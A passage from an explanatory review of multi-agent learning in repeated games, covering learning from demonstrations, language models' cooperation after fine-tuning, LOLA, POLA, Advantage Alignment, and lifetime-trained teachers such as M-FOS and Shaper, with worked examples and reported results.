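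The random demonstrator walked straight to its chosen gate, so it showed the learner perfect navigation but poor cooperation, whereas a real beginner might do both badly.

Each game lasted 5,000 rounds. The demonstrator took over for three to six rounds at a time, and the learner then played alone for 10 to 50. On average, the learner received demonstrations in about five of every 30 rounds. The demonstrations stopped after round 4,000, so the last 1,000 rounds show how the learner played without help.

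The table shows what happened when two learners using the same algorithm met, with ten runs per pairing.

| Demonstrators | Two Imitators | Two MCRL-LbD learners |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat for both | Cooperated | Cooperated |
| Tit-for-tat for one, random for the other | Played as if at random | Cooperated in 9 runs |
| Random for both | Played at random | Cooperated in 5 runs, defected in 5 |
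| Improving for both | Cooperated in 1 run, defected in 9 | Cooperated in 4 runs, defected in 6 |

The advantage of learning from results is clearest in the mixed pairing. An Imitator taught by the random demonstrator keeps choosing gates at random. Its partner, which imitates tit-for-tat, repeats those choices one round later, so each needs about 20.75 steps, the average of the four outcomes. An MCRL-LbD learner given the same random demonstrations can discover that cooperating with a tit-for-tat player saves steps. In nine of ten runs, the learner trained on tit-for-tat demonstrations taught its partner to cooperate, and the two averaged between 16 and 17 steps.

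The early demonstrations led two Imitators with improving teachers to defect, and the later ones gave them no reason to stop. Crandall and colleagues had expected the two learners to cooperate, since their teachers end up playing tit-for-tat. But while both players are defecting, a tit-for-tat teacher also defects, so its demonstrations look just like those of a teacher who always defects.

Imitator also never discards old demonstrations. The early and late demonstrations mostly show the same response to a partner's defection, but they show conflicting responses to its cooperation. Averaging them probably produces a version of tit-for-tat that leans towards defection.

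### Other partners

Imitator was better than MCRL-LbD at teaching an ordinary reinforcement learner to cooperate. It got the learner to cooperate in every run with either the tit-for-tat or the improving demonstrator. MCRL-LbD reached mutual cooperation in six of ten runs with the tit-for-tat demonstrator, and less often with the others. Imitator probably did better because it cannot adapt. It keeps copying tit-for-tat while its partner learns, whereas MCRL-LbD may give up tit-for-tat when its partner defects early on.

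The ordinary learner also made random moves 10 percent of the time, so it could discover by chance that an Imitator answers cooperation with cooperation. This may explain why an Imitator with an improving teacher succeeded here but usually failed with another Imitator.

Adapting helped MCRL-LbD against a partner that chose gates at random. Against this partner, defecting takes 17.5 steps on average and cooperating takes 24. MCRL-LbD learned to defect regardless of its demonstrator, while Imitator kept copying its demonstrator, and a faithful copy of tit-for-tat averages 20.75 steps. With SPaM, MCRL-LbD learned to cooperate regardless of the demonstrations. No combination of algorithm and demonstrator did as well as possible with all three partners, but MCRL-LbD taught by tit-for-tat came closest.

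### How many demonstrations, and of what

*Using Human Input to Enhance Learning in Repeated Stochastic Games* (Altakrori, 2011), a master's thesis supervised by Crandall, further compares the same algorithms. It treats the gate game as a simplified electricity market, where an agent must act for a customer who isn't always available to guide it. The number and frequency of demonstrations affected Imitator more than MCRL-LbD, though Imitator settled on its final behaviour sooner. Altakrori concluded that MCRL-LbD learned the desired actions however much the demonstrator knew. This conclusion is more optimistic than the results above, where two learners with random demonstrators cooperated in only half of the runs.

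A learner can need fewer demonstrations if it chooses what to ask. In *Genetic Algorithms in Repeated Matrix Games*, Hassan and Crandall (2013) used a learner that keeps a population of strategies. Each strategy specifies a move for all 64 possible histories of the last three rounds, and the most successful strategies survive and recombine. At regular intervals, the learner picked the four histories on which its strategies disagreed most, giving more weight to successful strategies, and asked a teacher which move to make in each. It asked only 100 questions in 100,000 rounds.

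The teacher was again simulated. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, answers based on tit-for-tat raised the learner's average payoff against a Q-learner from about 1.5 to nearly 2, still well below the 3 each player gets from mutual cooperation. The answers brought no significant gain when two such learners played each other, and made little difference against GIGA-WoLF, a no-regret learner that always ended up defecting.

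Copying is much harder when the partner's behaviour depends on the whole history of play. With two actions per player, ten rounds can unfold in about a million ways. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) considers partners that recognise one another by a secret opening sequence and may spend the rest of the game punishing anyone who gets it wrong. A learner that can only copy then needs examples of nearly every possible opening. Imitator avoids this problem by considering only the current and previous rounds, but it would fail with such partners.

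Loftin and colleagues propose that the learner copy only until play is going well and then commit to a fixed mix of actions. They choose the mix so that the partner's best response earns the partner at least about as much as before, which is enough to guide a no-regret partner. The number of examples needed still grows exponentially, but with the length of the copied opening instead of the whole game. However, the method aims for the best equilibrium of a single round, as Yorulmaz and Başar's planner does, so mutual defection would count as success in the prisoner's dilemma.

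Demonstrations can also leave out behavior that a strategy depends on. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, 2024) shows that a learner can match an expert in every situation the expert encountered and still be vulnerable to self-interested players, whose deviations lead to situations the expert never encountered. If a tit-for-tat teacher plays a partner that always cooperates, for example, the demonstrations contain no punishment. A learner that copies them may cooperate unconditionally, which a self-interested partner would learn to exploit.

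This is less of a concern when cooperation is already an equilibrium and the learner only has to find it. Lerer and Peysakhovich added demonstrations to *self-play*, in which an agent practises against copies of itself. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) explains that the demonstrations widened the range of starting points from which the agent would learn an existing convention.

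Verma and Acar (2022), in *Learning to Cooperate with Human Evaluative Feedback and Demonstrations*, used demonstrations from real people. Two Q-learners with neural networks controlled cannons and had to shoot down spaceships together. Demonstrations improved their results modestly, and having a person press a button to reward cooperation helped more. But the agents had no conflict of interest. Both earned the most for each ship they destroyed when they contributed equally, so neither could gain by exploiting the other.

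### Language models trained on examples

Language models' normal training usually includes learning from demonstrations through *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers train a model to reproduce sample answers to many kinds of request. Few of these requests involve repeated games. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of models before and after this stage, using 200-round games in which copies of each model played one another. After fine-tuning, the models cooperated about 8 percentage points less when they could see the last 40 rounds instead of the last two. Before fine-tuning, the difference was about 1 point. In a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma with 40 rounds visible, the models cooperated about 54 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 14 percent after it. The developers of each family used different sample answers, so the comparison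 can't identify which answers caused the drop.

Examples chosen to encourage long-term thinking had the opposite effect. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the written reasoning of six models in a public goods game, where three players decide whether to pay into a shared pool. They kept 1,751 training examples that focused on future benefits rather than past grievances. They did not select examples by their final move, but 98 percent ended in cooperation. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small language model, on these examples and had copies of it play each other. The table gives the players' average cooperation rate, in percent, when the model could see the last 80 rounds.

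| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 50.3 | 99.9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3 | 100.0 |
| Trust game | 34.8 | 100.0 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 16.6 | 95.9 |

The training examples came only from the public goods game, so what the model learned carried over to the other three games. The effect was less reliable in the traveller's dilemma, where 12 to 25 percent of runs collapsed into undercutting when 5, 20 or 40 rounds were visible.

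The same researchers also changed the game history shown to models during play, without training them. In the trust game, they replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation. The cooperation rate of Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model, rose from 6.9 to 97.4 percent, while that of the original Mistral-7B rose only from 34.8 to 45.4 percent. The invented records gave the models an example to follow but also misrepresented the partner as cooperative, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

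Because the fine-tuned Mistral-7B played only copies of itself, its results don't show whether it learned to cooperate conditionally. A model that always cooperates would score just as well in these tests, but a defector could exploit it in every round. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), which trained models with rewards instead of examples, did include an opponent that always defects.

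## LOLA and its successors: steering the learner's next update

A learner can copy tit-for-tat from examples, but somebody has to know the strategy first. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA), by Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), describes how a teacher can find such a strategy by itself. A naive learner's next change of strategy depends on how the teacher is playing now, so a teacher that can calculate this dependence can choose its play to make the learner's next step benefit the teacher. Baumann's planner later used a similar calculation to benefit the whole group.

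### The update, step by step

Let x be the teacher's strategy and y the learner's, each a single number for now. The players' expected payoffs, V_T and V_L, both depend on x and y.

1. A naive teacher would treat y as fixed and move x by α · ∂V_T/∂x, a small step in the direction that raises its own payoff.
2. The learner really is naive, so the teacher expects it to move y by Δy = η · ∂V_L/∂y, where η is the learner's learning rate.
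3. The LOLA teacher therefore tries to maximise V_T(x, y + Δy), its payoff after the learner's step.
4. For a small step, this is roughly V_T(x, y) + Δy · ∂V_T/∂y, a first-order Taylor expansion.
5. Δy itself depends on x, so the teacher's gradient gains a second term:

Δx = α · [ ∂V_T/∂x + η · ∂V_T/∂y · ∂²V_L/∂x∂y ]

The factor ∂V_T/∂y is what the teacher would gain if y rose slightly. The last factor measures how much a change in x would strengthen the learner's incentive to raise y. Their product is positive when raising x pushes the learner in a direction that helps the teacher. (Foerster and colleagues ignore the fact that ∂V_T/∂y also depends on x.)

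### An example with one number per player

Take the standard prisoner's dilemma and a learner without memory that cooperates with probability y. The teacher always defects after the learner defects, and cooperates with probability x after the learner cooperates. At x = 1 it plays tit-for-tat, and at x = 0 it always defects. The teacher cooperates in a share xy of rounds, so the average payoffs are

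V_T = 1 + 4y − xy − xy²

V_L = 1 − y + 4xy − xy²

Suppose x is 0.2, y is 0.5 and η is 0.5.

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's ordinary gradient | −y − y² | −0.75 |
| Learner's gradient | −1 + 4x − 2xy | −0.4 |
| Teacher's gain if y rises | 4 − x − 2xy | 3.6 |
| Effect of x on the learner's gradient | 4 − 2y | 3 |
| LOLA's extra term | 0.5 × 3.6 × 3 | 5.4 |

A naive teacher would lower x, because returning a favour lowers its payoff, and the learner would cooperate less too. The LOLA teacher's gradient is −0.75 + 5.4 = 4.65, so it raises x. Once x passes 1/(4 − 2y), which is 1/3 when y is 0.5, the learner's gradient turns positive and the learner starts to cooperate more.

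Where the two players settle depends on the learner's learning rate.

| η | Teacher's x | Learner's cooperation rate | Teacher's payoff | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 58% | 3.00 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 100% | 3.67 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 |

LOLA considers only the learner's next update, so the teacher rewards cooperation only as far as that one update benefits the teacher. The teacher is therefore generous to a fast learner, which changes a lot in one update, but gives a slow learner too little reward for it ever to cooperate fully.

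Suppose the teacher can also adjust its probability of cooperating after the learner defects. Cooperating after a defection weakens the learner's incentive to cooperate, so the extra term pushes this probability down while pushing x up. Together, these changes move the teacher towards tit-for-tat.

### What LOLA achieved in 2017

Foerster and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. They also used matching pennies, where one player wins a point if two coins show the same side and the other wins it if they differ. In its only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. In both games, the players remembered the last round and knew the exact formulas for their expected payoffs.

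| Pairing | Prisoner's dilemma, payoff per round | Matching pennies, how often players reached the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | −1.99 each | 0% |
| LOLA and a naive learner | LOLA −1.28, learner −1.54 | Not reported |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.04 each | 98.8% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA earned more than a naive learner would have in its place, whichever partner it faced. A naive learner also earned more with LOLA than with another naive learner, but it gained less than LOLA did. Two LOLA agents usually learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat. In 2026, Lee and colleagues reproduced almost exactly the payoffs for two LOLA agents and for two naive learners.

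In matching pennies, the average payoff is always zero, so LOLA and naive learners differ in stability instead. Naive learners drifted to nearly fixed choices that their opponents could exploit, and their payoffs varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.37, against 0.02 for LOLA). Foerster and colleagues suggest that a LOLA agent takes into account that moving away from equal probabilities may raise its payoff now, but the opponent's next update will exploit the change.

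Unlike SPaM, LOLA produced reciprocity from self-interest and a prediction of the partner's learning, which is why many later researchers tried to fix its faults instead of abandoning it.

### Estimating the learner's strategy

LOLA's most obvious fault is that it needs to know the learner's parameters, which a real opponent would seldom reveal. Foerster and colleagues tried estimating them by finding the parameters that make the learner's observed moves most likely. In Coins, the grid game described earlier, naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80 percent of the coins two LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they could read each other's parameters, compared with about 60 percent when they had to estimate them.

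Part of the problem is that a neural network can produce the same behaviour with many different sets of weights, so the teacher can't tell which set the learner has by observing it. Even with a perfect estimate of the learner's strategy, the teacher would still need the learner's payoffs and learning rate.

### When two LOLA agents meet

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, showed that LOLA agents can drive each other away from a good outcome. In their example, two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and push with forces x and y. Their losses, which they want to make small, are

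L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x

L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

In the tandem game, each of two riders finds it easier to pedal forwards, but the tandem moves smoothly only if one of them gives way. If x and y are the riders' actions, two naive learners settle wherever x + y = 1, and their losses then add up to zero. Two LOLA agents with learning rate η can settle only where x + y = (1 − 2η)/(1 − 4η). At a learning rate of 0.1, that sum is 4/3 and the average loss is 4/9. Each LOLA agent pushes harder because it expects the other to yield, and Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

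An older method, LookAhead, also predicts the partner's next step but ignores the teacher's influence on that step, which removes LOLA's extra term. LookAhead converges properly but mostly defects in the prisoner's dilemma. Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) restores the extra term with a weight p between 0 and 1, and lowers p when the term opposes LookAhead's direction too strongly. Near a fixed point, SOS sets p to the squared length of the ordinary gradient, so the term fades as the players converge.

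Letcher and colleagues proved that SOS converges to a stable resting point if it starts near one and takes small enough steps. Its losses in the tandem game averaged zero, and in the prisoner's dilemma it learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA. But the stable point it reaches may not be a good one. Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* that both LOLA and SOS tend to end in the worse equilibrium of a stag hunt, where each agent earns 1 instead of 4.

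Researchers had suspected that the trouble arose because each LOLA agent wrongly assumes the other is a naive learner. A second-order LOLA agent instead models its partner as a LOLA agent, a third-order agent models its partner as second-order, and so on. Foerster and colleagues had found that a second-order agent gained nothing against LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma, and both players earned slightly less. Higher orders can also make the predictions worse, because the successive updates may grow without limit.

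Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, avoided the ladder. Their method trains two neural networks, f₁ and f₂, that propose an update for each player, until both of these equations hold as closely as possible:

f₁ = −η · ∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)

f₂ = −η · ∇₂L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the players' parameters. Each player's update is then correct given the other's actual update. COLA converged at a wider range of learning rates than LOLA, but Willi and colleagues proved that correct beliefs do not restore the lost resting points, so the false belief did not cause their loss. In the prisoner's dilemma, COLA agents earned nearly the maximum total payoff without learning tit-for-tat. This is a poor outcome for teaching because a strategy that earns well with a copy of itself may give another learner no reason to cooperate.

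### The same strategy, stored differently

LOLA's behaviour also depends on how a program stores a strategy. In the one-number example, suppose the program stores the learner's cooperation probability as y = w/2 and updates w. Every gradient with respect to w is half as large, and LOLA's extra term contains two of them, so it shrinks to a quarter of its size. A learning rate of 0.4, which would have been just enough for full cooperation, now works like a rate of 0.1, and the learner ends up cooperating 58 percent of the time.

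Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* that LOLA's results depend on how the policy is parameterised. When the policy was a table of probabilities, LOLA reliably found tit-for-tat after some tuning. It never did after they transformed the table's parameters, even though the transformed table could still represent every possible strategy. With neural networks, LOLA failed when the gains from cooperation were low. This dependence also undermines opponent modelling, since two equally accurate models of the learner can lead to different updates.

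Their replacement, POLA, measures the size of a step by how much the player's behaviour changes. The teacher looks for the new strategy x′ that maximises

V_T(x′, y′) − β · D(x, x′)

D is the difference between the old and new probabilities of each action, and β sets how strongly the teacher avoids large changes. The learner's predicted response y′ comes from the same kind of calculation. Zhao and colleagues proved that this method gives identical strategies identical updates, even if the program stores them differently, as long as each calculation has a single best answer.

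Finding that answer exactly is usually impossible, so POLA approximates it with many small steps. When players could remember the whole game, POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and mostly defected against a player that always defected. LOLA agents often learned to defect. POLA also worked with an estimated model of the partner, performing only slightly worse in Coins. Each update requires many simulated games, so POLA needs a simulator of the game.

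### From parameters to values

POLA still looks only a few learning steps ahead. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) found that an opponent can exploit a finished POLA agent in Coins by continuing to optimise against it, earning more than it would by cooperating fully.

They replaced the predicted learning step with a "detective", a neural network trained to approximate the best response to whatever strategy it faces. The detective simulates games between the teacher and a random player to see how each of its own possible moves would turn out. The teacher then calculates how changing its strategy would change the detective's choices. Checking every option in turn, as Bully does, is impossible when there are too many strategies to list. (M-FOS takes a third route and trains over whole learning runs.)

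A teacher trained only in this way learns to rely on its opponent's leniency and may fail to cooperate with a copy of itself. Aghajohari and colleagues therefore also trained it against copies of itself, which in symmetric games amounts to sharing rewards. When they tested the teacher against a planning algorithm that searched for the best response, the algorithm cooperated fully.

The same group then found a way to influence a learner with less computation, through its estimates of what each action is worth (its Q-values). *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque et al., 2024) assumes that the learner chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q), as Brafman and Tennenholtz's learners did at a temperature of 1. If the teacher becomes more likely to defect after the learner defects, the learner's Q-value for defecting falls, and the formula gives the resulting change in its behaviour. The teacher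 doesn't have to simulate a learning step or know the learner's parameters. It can use its own estimate of the learner's Q-values, though this requires knowing the learner's payoffs.

LOQA reached a strategy resembling tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. In Coins, two LOQA agents averaged 0.3 points per step, compared with 0.35 for two players that always cooperate. Against a constant defector, LOQA agents lost 0.05 points per step. Training on Coins took two hours, compared with eight for POLA. After long training, however, LOQA agents encountered almost only mutual cooperation and became less likely to retaliate. Reciprocator had a similar weakness.

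### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced LOQA's calculation to a small change in ordinary policy-gradient learning. Such a learner makes an action more likely when its *advantage* is positive, meaning that the round's moves led to a higher expected payoff than usual in that state. Advantage Alignment replaces the teacher's advantage A_T in round t with

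A*(t) = A_T(t) + β · δ · [ Σ δ^(t−k) · A_T(k) ] · A_L(t)

The sum runs over all earlier rounds k, δ is the discount factor, and A_L is the learner's advantage. The weight β reflects how strongly the learner favours actions with high values. The teacher adds up how well the game has gone for it so far, then multiplies the total by how good the current moves are for the learner.

| So far, play has gone | The present action helps the learner | The present action harms the learner |
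|---|---|---|
| well for the teacher | More likely | Less likely |
| badly for the teacher | Less likely | More likely |

For example, let β be 1 and δ be 0.9, and suppose the learner's defection in the last round gave the teacher an advantage of −2. The sum is then −1.8. If defecting now gives the learner an advantage of −1, the teacher adds 0.9 × (−1.8) × (−1) = 1.62 to its own advantage for defecting. Reciprocator's extra reward has nearly the same form, but Zhou and colleagues added it by hand, while Duque and colleagues derived their term from the teacher's own payoff and a model of how the learner chooses.

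They also proved that LOQA's extra term has the same form apart from a scaling factor, and that LOLA's has a similar form under a condition on how the strategies are stored. If the players are already at a Nash equilibrium, the new term is zero, so it doesn't move them.

In a bargaining game, two players bid for items that are worth 5 to one of them and 1 to the other. Ordinary PPO learners bid high for everything. PPO learners trained on the sum of both payoffs left each item to the player who valued it more, but selfish learners exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents shared the items with each other and resisted a player that always bid high.

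The hardest test was Commons Harvest, in which seven players pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the algorithm being tested played alongside two exploitative players. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a specially trained exploiter scores 1, Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 and the best alternative scored 0.94. Each score comes from the best of ten trained agents, so a typical run may do worse. The results on the simpler prisoner's dilemma are in more doubt, because Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the strategies reported for either LOQA or Advantage Alignment.

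### A climate investment game

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applies Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulated economy with five companies and three investors over 100 years. Companies decide how much of their capital to spend on limiting climate change, and investors decide which companies to fund. Heat, heavy rain and drought destroy capital, but become less likely as the companies' combined climate spending grows.

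The game as published was not much of a dilemma. Even investors who cared almost entirely about the climate hardly changed the outcome. Duque and colleagues showed in a simplified version that a dilemma arises only when each dollar buys a moderate amount of protection, so that spending benefits the group but leaves the company that pays worse off. If a dollar buys very little protection, spending is a waste for everyone, and if it buys a great deal, selfish companies will spend without encouragement. To reach the middle range in the full game, they made spending 70 times as effective as in the original calibration, which limits how far the results apply to real climate policy.

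In the modified game, Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than ordinary PPO, including PPO with rewards for climate-friendly choices. Its agents brought climate risk down to the lowest level the game allows and spent less than the PPO agents, because they shared the cost and spent mainly when risk was rising. The PPO agents spent too much, which is odd because selfish companies in this dilemma should spend too little. Their problem seems to have been poor coordination as much as selfishness.

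PPO agents trained on everyone's summed payoffs stopped finding the best outcome once there were more than two companies and two investors. Duque and colleagues suggest that each agent then struggles to tell which part of the total it caused. Early in training, Advantage Alignment has a helpful bias towards actions that benefit the other agents. An improving agent's value estimates lag behind its results, so its past advantages are positive on average, which makes the extra term favour those actions. The bias fades as the estimates catch up.

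The two methods were also trained differently in the comparison. With Advantage Alignment, all companies shared one set of parameters and all investors shared another, while each PPO agent learned separately because sharing parameters made PPO worse. Every other company that an Advantage Alignment company faced was therefore a copy of itself, so it never had to persuade a competitor that learned separately to cooperate.

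## Teachers trained over whole learning lifetimes: M-FOS, Shaper and learning-aware agents

LOLA and its successors predict the learner's next update or its response to the teacher's current strategy. A teacher can instead treat the learner's whole training run, from its first random moves to its last update, as one long game, and use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the strategy that earns the teacher the most total reward.

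### The meta-game

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, call this long game the *meta-game* and their teacher M-FOS. Each step of the meta-game is an *episode*, which is one complete run of the underlying game. The learner updates its strategy after each episode.

| Part of the meta-game | Meaning |
|---|---|
| State | The strategies both players used in the last episode |
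| Action | The teacher's strategy for the next episode |
| Reward | The teacher's payoff in that episode |
| Change of state | The learner's update after the episode |

If x and y are the teacher's and learner's strategies, the teacher maximises

V_T(x₁, y₁) + V_T(x₂, y₂) + … + V_T(x_N, y_N)

where the learner's own rule produces each new y. LOLA needs a formula for that rule. In the meta-game, the rule is just part of the environment, like the rules of the prisoner's dilemma. Reinforcement learning works by trying actions and observing the rewards, so the teacher doesn't need to know the rule or the learner's payoffs.

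In 1996, Brafman and Tennenholtz also used a decision process whose state was the learner's condition, but they computed the best policy from a known learning rule. In M-FOS, the teacher instead learns its policy by practising on many learners. Each learner starts afresh and makes 100 updates, and the teacher improves its policy between these lifetimes. Zhou and colleagues object that such methods need exponential amounts of experience.

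### Three teachers and what they remember

In simple matrix games, M-FOS takes both players' memory-one strategies as input and outputs a complete new strategy for itself. It therefore needs no model of how the learner updates, but it does have access to the learner's exact strategy. In larger games, its input is only a record of the last episode. One neural network summarizes that record for a second network, which plays the next episode.

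Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, use a simpler teacher that keeps the same memory-one strategy for the learner's whole lifetime. In an inner loop, a new learner makes 50 updates against this strategy. In an outer loop, the teacher adjusts its strategy to raise its total payoff over those 50 updates. After training, the teacher no longer learns, so it is a committed teacher like Godfather, except that its strategy was found by search.

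Balaguer and colleagues ran the outer loop in two ways. One version calculates how a change in the teacher's strategy would affect every later update, which requires access to the learner's inner workings. The other makes small random changes to the strategy, tests them on 256 learners and moves towards the changes that scored best. Over 10,000 outer steps, this takes about 2.5 million simulated learners per game. In eleven of twelve two-by-two games, the teacher matched the best of several alternatives, such as tit-for-tat and always defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma, it did significantly better than all of them.

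Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, distinguish two kinds of memory. *History* is memory of the current episode, which a teacher needs in order to respond to a defection. *Context* is memory of earlier episodes, which lets the teacher see how the learner is changing. Their teacher, Shaper, keeps both in a single network, and they clear its memory only when a new learner arrives.

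| Teacher | History | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Good Shepherd | Last round | None |
| M-FOS (larger games) | Current episode | Summary of earlier play |
| Shaper | Current episode | All earlier episodes |

Memory helps a teacher in matching pennies. If a fixed strategy favours heads, the learner will discover this and exploit it, so the Good Shepherd, which plays a fixed strategy, can do no better than choose at random. A teacher with memory can let the learner adapt and then switch strategy. Against a PPO learner, Shaper averaged 0.9 points a round, M-FOS 0.8 and the Good Shepherd 0.

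Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of context in the prisoner's dilemma by freezing the learner after two episodes. With context, Shaper adapted its play to the frozen strategy and averaged −0.8 a round, compared with −1.25 without it. In matching pennies with 100-round episodes, however, Shaper did equally well without context because the current episode contained enough information about the learner.

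### The learner cooperates, but the teacher often doesn't

Both research groups used a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so the two average payoffs determine both cooperation rates. The first three rows below use results from Lu and colleagues, and the last three from Khan and colleagues, whose learners used PPO.

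| Teacher and partner | Teacher's payoff | Partner's payoff | Teacher cooperates | Partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS, naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 | 40% | 95% |
| M-FOS, LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 | 36% | 82% |
| M-FOS, M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 | 99% | 99% |
| Shaper, PPO learner | −0.1 | −2.8 | 10% | 100% |
| M-FOS, PPO learner | −0.6 | −2.3 | 27% | 83% |
| Good Shepherd, PPO learner | −1.0 | −1.3 | 80% | 90% |

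Shaper is a nearly perfect teacher if judged only by how often its learner cooperates, but it hardly cooperates itself, and the learner would have earned more by defecting in every round. M-FOS and Shaper learned to exploit other players without being programmed to, because they were trained only to maximize their own payoff.

Some of these results, which researchers usually call extortion, are worse for the learner than true extortion. In true extortion, cooperating is the learner's best response, so the learner must earn at least the −2 it could get by always defecting. Suppose the learner always cooperates and the teacher cooperates in a fraction c of rounds. The learner earns −3 + 2c, so c must be at least 1/2. The teacher earns −c, so it can't earn more than −0.5. Shaper earns −0.1, well above that limit.

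Shaper can earn this much only because its learner fails to find the best response. Lu and colleagues observed something similar with M-FOS, which plays tit-for-tat until the learner is cooperative, then alternates between an extortion-like strategy and defection. The learner takes one small step at a time, so it is always adjusting to a strategy that the teacher is about to change.

They also trained M-FOS against a learner that sees the teacher's next strategy and works out the best response to it, which makes this trick impossible. M-FOS then averaged −0.71 using a strategy that closely resembled one of Press and Dyson's extortionate strategies.

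How far a teacher exploits its partner also depends on how well its training algorithm searches. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with both PPO and a genetic algorithm, and the table shows the better result for each pairing. M-FOS learned to exploit LOLA only when trained with the genetic algorithm. When trained with PPO, it ended up cooperating with LOLA, and both agents earned about −1.

In chicken, committing early mattered more than planning ahead. LOLA drives straight after a single update, and M-FOS, which had to start from a random strategy, gave way and earned −0.94. When M-FOS could also choose its opening strategy, it earned 0.5 against LOLA. When two LOLA agents played each other, neither gave way and they averaged −86, where a crash gives each player −100.

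### Coin Game and larger worlds

Cooperating in *Coin Game*, the grid game called Coins in earlier sections, takes a sequence of moves rather than the single move it takes in a matrix game, because a player has to collect its own coins and leave the other player's alone. A player that takes one of the other's coins gains 1 point, and the other player loses 2. If both take every coin they can reach, each player's expected score is zero.

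Lu and colleagues paired M-FOS with a PPO learner on a three-by-three grid. M-FOS scored 44.3 and the learner scored −24.6. The learner took more and more coins of its own colour, so it was learning to cooperate with a teacher that exploited it. Two M-FOS agents scored 20.6 each, for a joint score of 41, about twice the 19.6 that M-FOS and the learner earned together.

Khan and colleagues later showed that Coin Game is a poor test of teaching. The Good Shepherd, which has almost no memory, scored 5.4 an episode there, compared with Shaper's 4.6. It needed little memory because players can often tell from the grid what has just happened. For example, if both players and a coin are on the same square, one player has almost certainly just tried to take the other's coin. Skilled teachers could also pick up every coin before a beginner reached any, so the beginner learned nothing. Khan and colleagues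 solved this by centring each player's view of the grid on its own position, which helped beginners learn.

In Coin Game, Shaper didn't exploit learners any less as they gained experience. When learners kept adapting to Shaper for 5,000 episodes, they averaged −4.8 per episode, compared with −3.4 in the standard test.

The same researchers built a harder test, *IPD in the Matrix*, on an eight-by-eight grid where players see only part of the grid. Players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When one player hits the other with a beam, they play a round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each player's mix of coins determines its probability of cooperating.

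| Teacher | Teacher's score | Learner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 22.4 | 21.5 |
| Good Shepherd | 16.2 | 24.4 |
| M-FOS | 15.5 | 23.9 |
| None (two naive learners) | 5.6 | 5.6 |

Here the learners did about as well as their teachers or better, so a self-interested teacher does not always exploit its learner. Shaper taught in a way that matrix games don't allow. In the first 20 episodes it picked up nearly all the coins, especially the "defect" ones, leaving the learner mainly "cooperate" coins. The learner was rewarded for collecting those and kept doing so. Training one such teacher took about five days on eight graphics processors.

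### Changing the goal or the partners

The simplest way to stop a teacher from exploiting learners is to give it a different goal. Balaguer and colleagues did this in a game where four participants each decide how much of their money to put into a shared pool. The pool grows by 60 percent, and the teacher divides it among them. Each participant is tempted to put in nothing and take a share of what the others contribute. The researchers rewarded the teacher for the participants' average income instead of a payoff of its own.

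The teacher produced higher incomes than dividing the pool equally or in proportion to contributions, both with simulated learners and with people. In the human test, 236 groups of four played ten rounds for real money. The researchers removed 39 percent of the responses because many participants dropped out, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

A teacher can also keep its selfish goal and train with different partners. Lu and colleagues did this with *meta-self-play*, in which M-FOS trains against another M-FOS agent. Two M-FOS agents learning from scratch face the same problem as any two independent learners, and the outcome depends heavily on where they start. Lu and colleagues therefore began with only naive partners and gradually replaced them with M-FOS agents. The teachers ended with strategies close to tit-for-tat and cooperated in about 99 percent of rounds. *Analysing the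 Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes the same contrast between exploiting naive learners and reciprocating in meta-self-play.

In games with more than two players, adding teachers can lower the total payoff. In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) trained groups of Shaper agents in games with three to five players. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total payoff was highest when about a third of the players were teachers. Beyond that, the teachers exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily. Adding teachers did not raise the total payoff in a stag hunt that needed more than half the players to cooperate. It did raise the total payoff in a version of chicken where one player has to clear the snow for everyone, because the teachers coordinated on which learner would do the work.

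### Giving each action the right amount of credit

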